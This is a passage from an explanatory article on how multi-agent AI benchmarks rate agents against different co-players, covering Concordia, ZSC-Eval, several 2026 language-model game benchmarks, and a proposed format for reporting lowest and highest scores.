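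After the main test, the five best agents and a simple baseline played one another. The baseline, called the rational agent, had come sixteenth. The Elo ratings are calculated separately for each stage.

| Agent | With the organisers' co-players | With the other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
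| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

Only 26 points separated the top five agents in the main test. Under Elo's formula, that gap gives an expected result of 54 to 46, so chance could easily have changed their order. Megamind's fall from first in the main test to last in the final is more striking. It went from 111 points ahead of the baseline to 26 behind it.

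### Partners that people resemble

The Concordia finalists played one another because they had done well, so they may all have required similar responses. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for cooperation with strangers, creates partners and selects those that require different responses. "ZSC" stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without practice.

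1. Take the game's ordinary reward and add random bonuses and penalties for certain events, such as picking up an onion.
2. Train a partner with this reward, together with a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the partner.
3. Count how often each event happens when the best response plays with its partner, and write the counts as a list θᵢ.
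4. For any group of partners, make a table K with the entries Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and look for the group in which the determinant of K is largest.
5. Add earlier versions of the chosen partners, with which the best response earns only about half as much.

The partners keep the ordinary reward as part of their own, so that they don't sabotage the task.

The determinant measures how different the best responses are. Suppose the two events counted are fetching a plate and filling a pot. The best responses to partners A and B both fetch four plates and fill no pots, and the best response to partner C fetches no plates and fills four pots. For A and B, the determinant is 16 · 16 - 16 · 16 = 0. For A and C, it is 16 · 16 - 0 · 0 = 256. The method will therefore not choose A and B together, however different the two partners look. The unmodified formula also favours partners whose best responses contain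 more events. If the counts for A and C were eight instead of four, the determinant would be 4,096, although the two responses would be no more different in kind.

An agent's score with a partner is its reward divided by the reward of the best response to that partner. This is fairer than comparing rewards directly, because no agent can earn much with a clumsy partner. To combine the scores, Wang, Zhang and colleagues drop the lowest and highest quarters and average the rest. This protects the result from outliers, but it also removes the low scores that a minimum score is meant to show. An agent with the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 gets 0.8 overall, although it fails with two of its eight partners.

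To check their partners, the researchers ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens by how well the resulting agents cooperated with people. They compared this ranking with the rankings from three sets of artificial partners in the same kitchens. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order was the same as with people.

| Partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
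| Chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Networks that imitate human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by playing with themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places when paired with the agents in the last row. The correlation between the two rankings is above zero only because one method came last with every set of partners. Without that method, it would be -0.8. Rankings with ZSC-Eval's partners were much closer to the rankings with people, although in Coordination Ring the networks that imitate people did just as well. The sample is small, with five methods and two kitchens.

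The agents also got lower scores with expert partners than with moderately able ones. An expert may have fixed habits that are unfamiliar to the agent, and the score compares the agent with a best response to those habits. A tester looking for an agent's worst partner should therefore include experts as well as clumsy partners.

### Language models with one another

Several benchmarks from 2026 fill all or most of the slots with language models. In the simplest design, every slot has the same model. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mostly uses this design to test models at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In one version of the test, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. This is encouraging because agents trained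 by reinforcement learning often do much worse with strangers than with copies of themselves. But the paper calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports the average score of every pair of models in each of eleven environments, with a standard error. Readers can look up each model's best and worst partner and weight the pairs as they like. The paper also separates play between exact copies of a policy from play between different policies from the same model, which many benchmarks treat as one case. Exact copies share every arbitrary habit, so they may coordinate well without being able to adapt to any other partner.

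In *PieArena* (2026), models negotiate with one another over matters such as hiring or a patent licence. The benchmark gives each model one skill estimate per scenario and one for all scenarios together, with Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed at 0. A single estimate can't show that a model does badly against one particular opponent. The ranking changes when the models get additional code to help them negotiate, because this helps weak models a lot and strong ones only a little. A full description of a participant therefore includes this code as well as the model's name.

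*SocialGym* (2026) provides evidence that co-players sometimes have very little effect on a model's rating. It rates models on 18 competitive games, using about 3,700 comparisons between players for each model. If all comparisons have equal weight, games with more players count for more because each round produces more comparisons. *SocialGym* also recalculated each model's rating using only its results against the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models, and the ratings changed little.

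This result is compatible with the upheaval in the Concordia final. A rating accounts for the strength of the opponents, so it changes only if a model does unexpectedly well or badly against a whole group. An average over three or four opponents and 18 games can hide one bad match-up. The opponents were all language models playing normally, and none had trained to beat a particular model. KataGo was superhuman against normal opponents but lost to an adversary trained against it. The ratings in *SocialGym* probably show how well these models do against each other on average, but they give little information about the lowest score a determined opponent could force.

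With more than two slots, even a full table of results for pairs of models may not be enough. *Agent Island* (2026), another benchmark of games between language models, lists as an open question whether groups of models will start to collaborate. If they do, a model's score will depend on how many of its allies are in the game, and only results for whole line-ups will show this.

### A reporting format

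A benchmark could report a range as well as its average. The report would need four parts, most of which already exist in at least one benchmark.

- **The participant pool.** For each agent, give the code or the exact model and prompt, any additional code around the model, and how the agent came to be in the pool. State whether developers could have seen it or received scores against it. The rules for invalid moves also belong here, because they affect what the other players face. In *SocialGym*, about 5% of the models' replies could not be used as written.
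- **The value for each line-up.** Give the average, the number of games and the standard error, and say which agent was in which slot and how many copies there were. If there are too many line-ups to test, explain how the tested ones were chosen.
- **The lowest and highest values found.** Name the line-ups that produced them, and play these again in fresh games. Say whether the search varied the co-players, the evaluated agents or both. If the rules set a theoretical limit, put it next to the value found.
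- **The search effort.** Say how many agents were trained to lower or raise the value, for how long and from which starting points. Include the searches that failed. If there was no search, say so.

Here is how this would look for the rock-heavy player from earlier, which chooses rock half the time:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participant pool | Two hand-written opponents, always rock and always scissors; one opponent trained against this player |
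| Value for each line-up | 0.00 against always rock, 0.25 against always scissors, -0.25 against the trained opponent; 10,000 rounds each, standard error about 0.01 |
| Lowest value found | -0.25, against the trained opponent, which always plays paper |
| Highest value found | 0.25, against always scissors |
| Search effort | For the minimum, one learner that tried each move 300 times; for the maximum, none |

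Readers can also calculate other properties from the values for each line-up. For example, the three averages here are many standard errors apart, so the player's reward dependency with these opponents is 1.

Without the trained opponent, the lowest value in the table would be 0, and the last row would show that nobody had searched for a lower one.
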